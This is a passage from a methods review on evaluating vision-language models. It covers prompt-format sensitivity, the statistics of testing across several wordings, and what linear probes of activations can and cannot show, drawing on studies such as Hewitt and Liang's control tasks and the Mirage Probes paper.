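| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 3 points | 3 points |
| **Gemma 3** | 1 point | 1 point |

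On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision ranked second-lowest when the answer options were labeled with lowercase letters in double brackets and placed on separate lines. It ranked first, with accuracy nearly 50 points higher, when they were labeled with capital letters and dots and separated by commas. Across all the models, numbers lowered accuracy by 10 points compared with lowercase letters, and capitals raised it by 6. Double brackets lowered it by 5 points compared with a single bracket. The separators hardly mattered.

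VLMs also tend to favour options in certain positions, so Rosenthal and colleagues asked each question repeatedly with the options rotated, but the format effects remained. Three methods designed to correct for biases in multiple-choice tests didn't solve the problem either. None put more than three of the seven models in the rank they had when accuracy was averaged over all 48 formats.

Many of the largest drops in accuracy may be unrelated to the images. With numbered options, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 sometimes produced no valid answers. The test allowed only as many tokens as the label needed, so a model that began with a word instead of a number scored zero, even if it would have gone on to give the right answer. Results still varied when Rosenthal and colleagues looked only at cases where over 75% of answers were valid, but invalid answers could still have lowered accuracy by many points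 in those cases. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL always gave valid answers, and their accuracy barely changed.

A new format could change even a model's confident answers. On V\*Bench, a test of fine detail, it hurt Qwen2-VL most on the fifth of questions where the model had been most confident. Some of this is expected, because the researchers chose those questions by their scores in the standard format, and questions picked for unusually high scores in one format tend to score lower in another.

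Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on text-only questions, using 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when its answers were scored by comparing the probabilities it gave each option. When another model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 points to 0.5. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's.

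People who marked a sample of the answers still found some real instability. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues present the other 73% as a sign of robustness, but a probe that compares individual answers would register every change in the 27%.

When a model judges the answers, the results also depend on the judge's prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using five paraphrases of the judging instructions. When the task was to mark factual answers as correct or not, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. A tester should therefore fix the judge's instructions in advance and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

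### How many answers change?

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, the pathology model SlideChat and a text-only version of Qwen3 on questions about microscope slides of tissue, worded in several equivalent ways. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Adding one line that gave the model a persona significantly changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

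Studies that count a question as unstable if any paraphrase changes the answer will report higher rates the more paraphrases they try. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the answer, a study that tries four will count about 19% of questions as unstable ($1 - 0.95^4$).

The paraphrases must also mean the same thing. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) checked this for 92,856 paraphrases of questions about chest X-rays. GPT-5-mini kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 91.6% of a sample of its decisions. Depending on the model tested, 3% to 37% of answers changed. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rephrasing "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to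 35%. Those questions are close in meaning, but a doctor might answer "yes" more readily when asked about any sign of a disease.

GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers on 500 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. The researchers picked those questions because models often changed their answers to them, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

A model's answers can also be stable because it doesn't use the image. MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM, changed fewer answers than the smaller MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but it also more often gave the same answer when the image was blank (85.0% against 66.4%). SlideChat was the most stable model in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it scored 74.8% with the slides and 74.4% without them.

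Some answers would have changed without any rewording. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) measured this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. They gave GPT-5.5 pictures from simulated robots' surroundings and asked whether the robot had hit something or was about to. For each task, they ran the original prompt three times on 120 clips, then tried three variants on the same clips.

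| GPT-5.5's accuracy | Recognising a collision | Warning of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt, three runs** | 45.0%, 48.3%, 42.5% | 49.2%, 49.2%, 50.8% |
| **Every sentence reworded** | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| **Answer letters reassigned** | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| **Answer letter only** | 39.2% | 48.3% |

Two runs of the unchanged prompt disagreed on about 10% of clips. The variants disagreed with the original on 8% to 18%, so at most a small part of the change came from wording. The model was worst at recognising collisions with the letter-only prompt, but that prompt also removed the distances and other details that the model normally wrote out first. It therefore changed how much the model could reason in writing, as prompts that request reasoning do, as well as the format.

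### Separating an effect from the wording

These results suggest a procedure for testing whether added text, such as a misleading caption, really changes a model's answers.

1. Write at least five wordings of the prompt before looking at any results, and have someone check that they ask for the same thing.
2. Use every wording in every condition, with the same questions and pictures throughout.
3. Run each combination several times if the model's answers vary from run to run.
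4. Include a condition with neutral filler, as long as the added text and in the same position. For a 20-word caption, this could be 20 words about the weather in another town.
5. Report the change for each wording as well as the average.

Filler can itself affect results, as blank images did in Jo and colleagues' document tests. Comparing filler with a condition where nothing is added shows how much of a change comes from length alone, and testing several fillers reduces the risk of relying on an unusual one.

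In this invented example, every condition uses the same 200 questions and five wordings. The tester adds either an advertisement or a misleading caption and compares each with neutral filler.

| | Filler | Advertisement | Change | Misleading caption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording 1** | 70% | 65% | −5 | 65% | −5 |
| **Wording 2** | 66% | 68% | +2 | 60% | −6 |
| **Wording 3** | 71% | 68% | −3 | 67% | −4 |
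| **Wording 4** | 65% | 69% | +4 | 59% | −6 |
| **Wording 5** | 68% | 67% | −1 | 64% | −4 |
| **Average** | 68.0% | 67.4% | −0.6 | 63.0% | −5.0 |

A tester who used only the first wording would conclude that the advertisement and the caption each lower the score by 5 points. Across all five wordings, the advertisement's average effect is −0.6 points, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 3.6. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 1.6. With the usual multiplier for five values, 2.78, the 95% interval runs from about −5.1 to +3.9, which includes zero.

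The changes for the misleading caption have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which gives an interval from −6.2 to −3.8. The tester can detect this effect, even though wording alone moves the filler score from 65% to 71%, because every wording appears in both conditions. A wording that makes the questions harder lowers both scores, so the interval's width depends on how much the change varies between wordings. If the tester had used wording 3 with filler and wording 4 with the caption, the drop would have looked like 12 points.

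The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of wording. A different set of 200 questions could also give a different result, and asking the same questions in more ways doesn't remove that uncertainty. To account for both, the tester can repeatedly draw random samples of questions and wordings and recalculate the average change each time.

Some researchers have checked their main findings by repeating tests with new prompts. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied conflicts between a picture and prior knowledge, and asked for an object's colour in eight ways. On average, three models gave the same result as under the original wording 93.9% of the time. InternVL-26B varied more, following the picture only 55% to 57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but over 76% with the other wordings. A tester who began with "Describe"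 would have greatly overestimated how often that model follows prior knowledge.

Other effects also hold up when the format changes. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when text, pictures or sound are corrupted. When the models wrote short answers without seeing any options, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.8 points more than in the multiple-choice version.

To support a claim that wording makes no difference, researchers can choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference falls within it. A non-significant result alone isn't enough. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used this kind of test on 1,037 text-only questions from law school admission tests, with a margin of 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in all nine comparisons between prompts. The smaller models also showed no significant differences, but they passed in none of the nine because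 their scores were too variable to rule out a 2-point difference.

### When only some wordings work

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model solves a problem with one wording and fails with another. Some think the model lacks the ability, because someone who understands a question can answer it however it is phrased. Others think the model has the ability but the failed prompt didn't bring it out, so performance with the best prompt is the fairer measure.

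A robot experiment clearly supports the second view. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The model succeeded in all 50 attempts when told to "fire up the stove", but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove". Its success with the first wording shows that it could see the stove and carry out the movements. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in a VLM when testing school mathematics. Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed nearly all the problems shown as images, but only when the instruction was typed separately.

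The first view is better supported when success depends on wording in ways users can't predict, as when a radiologist can't know which of two equivalent questions a model will answer correctly. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found that even larger text-only models answer questions correctly in at least one format clearly more often than in all formats. A score that counts success in any one format would hide this unreliability.

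Scoring a model by its best prompt is also vulnerable to chance. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on 100 questions. If the scores vary independently, the best score will average about 59%. The best prompt may also change when the test is repeated. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), with 50 school mathematics problems, the prompt that ranked first most often did so only about 40% of the time. The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another.

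Picking the best wording separately for each question is even more misleading. With ten wordings to choose from, a model that guesses among four options would get a question right at least once 94% of the time. The wording can also supply part of the answer, for instance by explaining a method the model wouldn't have used by itself. A long automatic search for better prompts, as in AutoPrompt, begins to resemble training.

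The two views require different evidence for saying that a model can't do something. If an ability counts only when the model shows it however the question is worded, repeated failures with a few ordinary prompts are enough, though "can't do it reliably" would be a more accurate claim. If an ability counts even when ordinary prompts don't reveal it, the tester has to search seriously for a prompt that works. One prompt that succeeds well beyond chance on new questions disproves the claim that the model can't do the task, while an unsuccessful search only makes that claim more likely.

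Publishing both the best score and the spread lets readers apply either standard. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do something close to this in *MM-InstructEval*, which has separate measures of best performance, average performance and stability for 45 models and ten instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) warns that reporting only the best prompt overstates how well a system will do in practice. An average, however, depends on which prompts the researchers include, so adding more careless-student prompts to *Promptception* would lower its average scores.

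Wang, Xu and Huang tried four prompts because a low score could mean that they "did not ask well". None brought GPT-5.5 close to a human expert, who was ahead by about 16 points at recognising collisions and 11 at warning of them. Four prompts are too few to rule out a better one, but a separate test on real recordings of a robot near people suggests that rewording the decision rule wouldn't have helped. In 49 of 50 clips, GPT-5.5's verdict on whether the robot was too close matched its own distance estimates, but those estimates were poor, with a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances.

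## What can be read from a model's internal activations?

GPT-5.5 may have estimated distances poorly in the robot test because its vision encoder failed to capture them, or because its language model failed to use what the encoder captured. Researchers can't tell which from the answers, so they try to find out by reading a model's activations, the vectors it computes between receiving the input and writing the answer.

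### How a trained probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a VLM's activations contain the colour of a certain shape in a picture.

1. Run the model, with its weights fixed, on many pictures in which the tester knows the colour.
2. Save the activation $h$ at one layer and one position. The language model passes its sequence through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every image patch and word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, there are 32 layers and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.
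3. Fit a classifier that predicts the colour from $h$.
4. Test the classifier on new pictures.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each colour. Multiplying it by $h$ and adding the offsets $b$ gives each colour a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for red, green and blue become 67%, 24% and 9%.

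If the probe does clearly better than guessing on the new pictures, the colour is decodable at that layer and position. The tester can repeat this at other layers to see where the information appears.

### How much did the probe learn by itself?

With eight colours, this probe has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights and eight offsets, so it can learn a lot from its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much. They probed ELMo, a text-only language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. In their control task, they gave each word an arbitrary tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so the probe had to memorise the tags.

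Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the arbitrary ones, its selectivity is 20 points. A probe that scores 92% and 90% is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 2 points, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang's own results show how large the difference can be.

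| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **With a hidden layer of 1,000 units** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **With a hidden layer of 10 units** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both tasks.

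This also makes selectivity hard to interpret. The control task gives each word an arbitrary tag, so it becomes easier when the activations identify the word clearly, whatever the probe can do alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task. The score would have ranked it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't establish where the accuracy came from or show that the model lacks the information.

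A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on text-only models to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they must have been using something besides position.

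### Shuffled labels on eight vision-language models

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, free software that saves activations from 16 open VLMs and more than 30 of their variants. To demonstrate it, they probed the middle and last layers of eight models for the answers to questions about CLEVR's geometric solids. The questions covered colour, material, number, shape and size, along with a set of yes/no questions. For each question, they trained a probe on the average of the activations at all input positions, then trained a second probe on shuffled labels as a control.

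With Qwen-7B and MiniCPM-o, the probes were almost perfect on many types of question and did much better than the controls. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, they did only slightly better than the controls, though the difference was usually statistically significant. Colour was the easiest property to decode across the eight models.

Shuffling labels is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. In theirs, each word keeps the same arbitrary tag throughout, so a probe with enough capacity can memorise the tags and score well on new sentences. Shuffling labels item by item leaves no pattern that carries over to new items, so even a very powerful probe will score about as well as guessing. Beating this control shows that the activations contain something relevant to the answer, but not how much of the answer the probe computed.

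The probes had a hidden layer of 512 units, and some of the questions need several steps. For example, one asks whether anything else is the same size as the brown object. The activations might contain the answer, or they might contain only the sizes and colours, with the probe making part of the comparison.

### Diagrams that the model answers wrongly

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, looked for information that a VLM has but doesn't put into its answers. They generated simple diagrams of five lettered shapes (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). They asked the VLM about 11 properties, mostly about node A or the edge between A and B, and trained linear probes for the same properties in the vision encoder and the language model. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model.

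| Property | Model's accuracy | Guessing | Where probes recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colour of node A** | 95.5% | 12.5% | Vision encoder |
| **Shape of node A** | 78.4% | 20% | Vision encoder |
| **Number of arrows into A** | 53.7% | 20% | Vision encoder |
| **Number of arrows out of A** | 40.6% | 20% | Vision encoder |
| **Number of nodes marked A** | 78.7% | 20% | Vision encoder |
| **Number of edges** | 83.8% | 20% | Vision encoder |
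| **Colour of edge AB** | 80.6% | 12.5% | Mainly language model |
| **Solid or dashed edge** | 85.7% | 50% | Mainly language model |
| **Whether A and B are joined** | 81.2% | 50% | Mainly language model |
| **Direction of edge AB** | 53.9% | 50% | Mainly language model |
| **Two-step path from A to B** | 55.9% | 50% | Language model, weakly |

The model answered questions about direction and paths only slightly better than guessing. But probes recovered direction from the activations at the question's words for the nodes, and their accuracy stayed high through the last layer. Probes for paths did only slightly better than guessing.

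The probes could decode a node's colour and shape from the area around the node. They could decode the counts from almost everywhere in the later layers of the vision encoder, including the blank background. Information about the edge between A and B became much easier to decode once both nodes had appeared in the question, which suggests that the language model gathers it from the image positions at that point.

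In an early version of the experiment, the test diagrams kept node A in the same place, so a probe reading the activation there could score 100% by outputting the colour at that position, without detecting that the node was A. Yoshida and colleagues removed this shortcut by adding training diagrams that had no node A and labelling them as such, so that a probe had to detect whether A was present.

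The standard for success is still generous. A property counts as decodable if a probe does better than guessing, and the reported score for each layer comes from its best position. If probes at 100 positions guessed independently on 200 pictures with two possible answers, the best would score about 59% on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring positions contain similar information and the probes can lose points by answering that the node is absent. But a property that barely passes this test, such as the existence of a path, may hardly be represented.

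The probe also had an advantage over the model because it learned from labelled examples which direction counts as "forward". The question about direction offers the choices "forward" and "backward" without defining them, so the model had to guess. Asking "Does the arrow point to A or to B?" would remove the ambiguity. If accuracy then rose sharply, the wording would explain most of the original failure.

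Yoshida and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,900 diagram questions in two ways.

| | Before training | Language model trained | Language model and vision encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of edge AB** | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| **Two-step path from A to B** | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Training only the language model raised accuracy on direction by 17 points. The vision encoder hadn't changed, so it must already have supplied enough information for those extra correct answers. The probes' accuracy stayed about the same, which is consistent with the model learning to use information it already had, though it may just have learned what "forward" means. For paths, most of the improvement came only when the vision encoder was trained too, so the original encoder may not have captured them well.

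Direction was also hard for the three other models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, which scored between 49.5% and 50.0%. LLaVA scored exactly 50.0%, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. One reason may be a lack of training examples. Only 0.03% of the texts in LLaVA's first training stage, and 0.10% in its second, describe which way an arrow points.

The main pattern also appeared in flowcharts, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on both direction and paths. All the properties tested were decodable, this time in the vision encoder as well. At the question's words, however, direction was decodable only in the middle layers and had faded by the last layer. The test pictures for questions about a particular node or edge were all variations of one flowchart, so these results may depend on its layout.

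### Capturing information and using it

When a probe recovers information that is missing from the model's answer, the error probably occurs after the point the probe read. If a probe can decode an arrow's direction halfway through the language model, the earlier parts must have captured it and passed it on. The later layers may then fail to connect the direction with the question, override it with the language prior, or map it to the wrong word.

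A failed probe is much less informative. Yoshida and colleagues point out that information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract, or spread over several positions. In their tests on the synthetic diagrams, for example, direction was hard to decode from the vision encoder but easier to decode later, in the language model. The language model gets its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder must have captured the direction in some form.

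The argument also depends on the probe's accuracy. If a probe recovers the direction in 65% of pictures and guessing would score 50%, the model may have failed to capture the direction in many of the other pictures, and those failures would still be perceptual.

### Comparing a model with its own vision encoder

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested the distinction between capturing information and using it by comparing VLMs with their vision encoders. They used four existing VLMs, each combining a different encoder with the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. The encoders' weights were frozen when the VLMs were built, so each encoder was identical alone and inside its VLM.

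They used six visual tasks that need little outside knowledge. In one, a dot marks a point in the first picture, and the model has to choose which of four dots in a second picture marks the same point. To get an answer directly from the encoder, the researchers took the vector $u$ for the patch under the first dot and compared it with the vector $v$ under each of the others, using cosine similarity:

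$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The dot with the highest value is the encoder's answer. This is a parameter-free probe that reads internal vectors, like Perturbed Masking with Dist. Only the depth task needed a trained component.

The following results are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text.

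| Task | Read from encoder | VLM with picture | VLM with blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match a point across two views** | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| **Match parts of similar objects** | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| **Match parts with the same function** | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| **Choose the closer object** | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| **Match an art style** | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| **Find the different 3D object** | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

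All four encoders, used alone, beat the VLM on every task. On matching points across views, the average gap was 45.5 percentage points. With DINOv2, the VLM did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one, and on two tasks it did better with the blank one. It also tended to choose the same letters either way, which suggests that its answers came largely from the language model's bias toward certain options. That bias could also explain why it scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the three tasks with four dots.

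Fu and colleagues applied their direct readings to the projection and then to each layer of the language model to find where the information was lost. The readings generally remained accurate, so the information had reached the language model, although some readings became much less accurate in the last layer. They also trained different parts of the VLM on each task, changing the same number of weights each time, and found that training the language model usually helped most.

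They also tested whether the prompts were limiting accuracy by training up to ten soft-prompt vectors placed before each question. Accuracy improved only slightly, and they concluded that wording wasn't the bottleneck. But the original question and answer format stayed the same, so asking the model to describe the marked points before choosing a letter might still have helped.

The encoder's task in this comparison is also easier. The researchers' code is given the locations of the dots and is written to compare them, while the VLM has to find the dots, read their letters and understand the question. Part of the gap may come from these extra steps. After training on the matching tasks, the language model gave more weight to the marked points, which suggests that finding them had been part of its difficulty. The VLM still fails to use visual information, but the comparison doesn't show that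 it would fail if the relevant patches were pointed out to it.

Fu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, three VLMs that were widely used at the time. They don't claim that vision encoders are good enough for every task. For example, people still judge 3D shape better than these encoders do.

Language models can also improve on what the encoder does alone. *Blinded by Language*, another comparison from 2025, found that VLMs were considerably better than their own encoders at counting and understanding relations, but 10–15% less accurate at tasks such as recognising objects. It attributed part of this deficit to scoring, because a VLM answers in words and can lose points for the wrong format. The same problem affected multiple-choice tests in which models had too few tokens to give a valid answer.

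### Changing the question and reading the result

Researchers can combine trained probes with altered prompts, as used in behavioural tests, by keeping the picture the same, changing the question, and seeing which activations change. Yu and Lee did this with photographs of dogs and the question "Does this image show an animal?" At each layer of the language model, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the activation at the last position in the prompt. They then tested the same probes on new photographs with three kinds of altered question.

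| Change | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | "image" becomes "picture" | Still "yes" |
| **Meaning** | "animal" becomes "plane" | "no" |
| **Answer format** | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | "1" |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of the changes had much effect on the probes in layers 1 to 4. In the middle layers, even small changes in wording lowered accuracy. Replacing "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40% at layer 13. In later layers, accuracy recovered when only the wording had changed but stayed low when the meaning had changed. When the answer format changed, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell again.

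Yu and Lee interpret this as four stages in which the model takes in the picture, combines it with the wording of the question, reaches a decision, and puts the decision into the required format.

| Stage | Layers in LLaVA-1.5 | Layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking in the picture** | 1–4 | 1 |
| **Combining it with the wording** | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| **Reaching a decision** | 12–15 | About 10–20 |
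| **Formatting the answer** | 16–32 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-NeXT had nearly the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5. It uses more image patches and different training data, but its language model has the same basic design. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's design determines how many layers each stage takes.

The names of the stages go beyond the evidence. The probes only identify breeds, and deciding whether a dog is an animal takes very little reasoning. A fall in accuracy shows that the activations have moved away from the patterns the probe learned with the original question. But the breed may still be just as easy to decode with a new probe, which Yu and Lee could test by training one on the altered question. Accuracy in the early layers may also be stable simply because little information about the breed has reached the last position yet, so accuracy is already low and can't fall far.

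The question can also change the activations at the picture's positions. In these language models, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so this can happen only if the question comes before the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used this order with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their pictures contained three coloured shapes, and a typical question was "What shape is left of the blue square?"

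Song and colleagues trained a probe to tell from a shape's image activations whether the question asked about that shape. The probe's accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. They then removed the question, or replaced it with a description of either all the shapes in the picture or three shapes that weren't there. They trained new probes for each case, and all were about 50% accurate in every layer.

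These controls rule out that the picture alone revealed the answer, for instance because the right shape was usually in a certain place. They also show that describing everything in the picture isn't enough. They don't test a prompt that mentions just one shape without asking about it. This omission matters most for the counting and yes/no questions in the same experiment, such as "How many shapes are red?", because the word "red" could make the red shape stand out even without a task. The question about the blue square avoids this problem because it never describes the shape the model has to find.

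Song and colleagues also measured whether a question strengthens the details it asks about, using averages instead of a trained probe. To find the direction that represents red, they took the average activation for red shapes and subtracted the average for all shapes:

$$v_{\text{red}} = \bar{h}_{\text{red}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

The further an activation extends in the direction for red, the more strongly it represents red. An instruction to focus on colour strengthened the model's representations of colours more than those of shapes, and an instruction to focus on shape did the reverse. For the spatial questions, the representations of the chosen object's colour and shape grew stronger several layers after the probe could first identify the object. Representations of colours and shapes that weren't in the picture changed little.

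In Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, by contrast, the information that probes could decode at the image positions hardly changed from layer to layer of the language model, while information about edges became much easier to decode at the words of the question. The order of the input could explain the difference, since their question seems to have come after the picture. Putting the question first might help a model pick out the right arrow. A 2025 study by Benlin Liu and colleagues, which Song and colleagues cite, found modest improvements on three visual tasks when text came before the picture.

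### Limits of trained probes

A trained probe requires access to the model's activations, and so in practice to its weights, which means outside researchers cannot use one on most leading commercial models. Yoshida and colleagues, Yu and Lee, and Song and colleagues all used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may organise visual information differently.

Researchers also have to choose in advance what to look for, such as the direction of an arrow or, in *Mirage Probes*, signs that an answer is a mirage. A probe can't reveal a property that nobody labeled. It can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the label. For example, a diagram with five edges usually has more ink than one with a single edge, so a probe for the number of edges might be measuring the amount of ink. Testing the probe on diagrams with thicker and thinner lines would help rule this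 out.

Even if a probe detects the right property, the model may not be using it. Yu and Lee's probes could identify a dog's breed from LLaVA's activations while the model was answering whether the picture showed an animal. The answer was "yes" for every breed, so the model didn't need the breed to answer. To find out whether a model uses certain information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

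## What should be concluded when answers and internal activations disagree?

A model can answer wrongly even when a probe recovers the right information from its activations, and correctly when the probe recovers nothing. For a question about which way an arrow points, the answer can be right or wrong and the probe can succeed or fail, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Probe recovers the direction | Probe doesn't recover the direction |
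|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model may have used the direction, or may have guessed from the question | The answer may have come from another source, or the probe missed information that the model used |
| **Wrong answer** | The model probably captured the direction and went wrong later | The model may never have captured the direction, or the probe missed it |

A probe can be right about a single picture by chance. Suppose a probe for a two-way choice is right on 80 of 100 pictures. If it is always right when the activations contain the information and picks at random when they don't, it gets 60 right from the information and 20 by chance. A quarter of its correct answers are then no evidence that the model captured the information.

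*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a stricter standard. It trained a probe at every layer of two Qwen models to recover the true count from Vo and colleagues' edited pictures, such as the dogs with five legs. It then examined the questions on which the models gave the familiar number instead, using only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out pictures. The probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at one or more middle layers in 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. The models therefore seem to have registered the true count in roughly half of the errors before prior knowledge overrode it, while the other half could still be failures to count.

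A model may also encode the parts of an answer without combining them. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) gave models problems in which exactly one subset of the candidates was valid. Probes identified the candidates in that subset more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

### Looking for mirages when the picture is present

A tester can easily spot a mirage when there is no picture. When there is one, the model might still answer without using it, and the answer alone won't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They built their labelled examples in four steps.

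1. GPT-4o-mini rewords each question four times, which makes five wordings with the original.
2. The model answers each wording with the picture and without it.
3. The answer with the picture counts as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the picture. It counts as non-mirage-like if, without the picture, the model expresses uncertainty or objects that it can't see one. The researchers discard cases where the model answers confidently both times but differently.
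4. If the five wordings of a question produce both labels, one answer of each kind forms a matched pair about the same picture.

Two answers use "similar words" if the cosine similarity between their word counts is above 0.7. "The scan shows a left fracture" and "The scan shows a right fracture" share five of their six words, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. They would meet the wording threshold but still fail because the answers differ.

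Matched pairs prevent a probe from succeeding just because mirages are more common for certain topics or pictures. They also leave few examples. VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA together provide 164 for Ovis and 738 for Qwen.

The following results come from the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Guessing would score 50%. The first row shows the results for a simple classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in the model's answer.

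| Trained on matched pairs, all benchmarks | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier using only the answer's words** | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| **Linear probe** | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| **Difference probe** | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The linear probes beat the word classifier by 7 and 9 points, which Ben-Levi and colleagues take as evidence that the probes detect more than wording. But they fed the finished answer back through the model before saving the activations, and most of their averaging methods included the answer's words. Those activations also encode word order and meaning, which the word classifier can't use. A harder test would be to train a probe on a text-only model's activations for the same answers.

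The linear probes don't always beat the word classifier either, although the paper claims they do. For one set of Ovis activations on MedXpertQA, the linear probe scored 63.3% and the word classifier 66.7%. When the researchers trained on unmatched examples, the word classifier did better on all benchmarks combined, with 75.7% against 71.4% for Ovis and 72.8% against 59.0% for Qwen. Without matching, wording alone could have explained the linear probes' accuracy.

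### Why the difference probe scores so high

The linear probe receives activations from one run, with the picture. The difference probe receives

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{no image}}$$

where the second term comes from a run without the picture. The researchers had already used a comparison between the same two conditions to create the labels. If the model says nearly the same thing both times, the label is "mirage-like", and the activations for the two answers should be similar. If the model objects that the picture is missing, the label is "non-mirage-like", and the activations will reflect that objection.

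A difference probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the run without the picture ended in an objection. This assumes that each run included its own answer, which the method description implies but doesn't state. The difference probe's 91.8% and 77.4% are not comparable with the linear probes' 72.2% and 61.2%, because it gets extra information directly relevant to the label. Its scores also aren't a good argument for the paper's suggestion to use it as a mirage detector, because anyone who has run the model both ways can simply compare the two answers.

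The labels can also mislead, because the method calls an answer mirage-like if the model would have given the same answer without the picture, even if the model used the picture. Ahmed and colleagues point out that *Mirage Probes* has no condition with a wrong picture. If the model gave the same answer with a wrong picture, that would be much better evidence that it wasn't using the picture.

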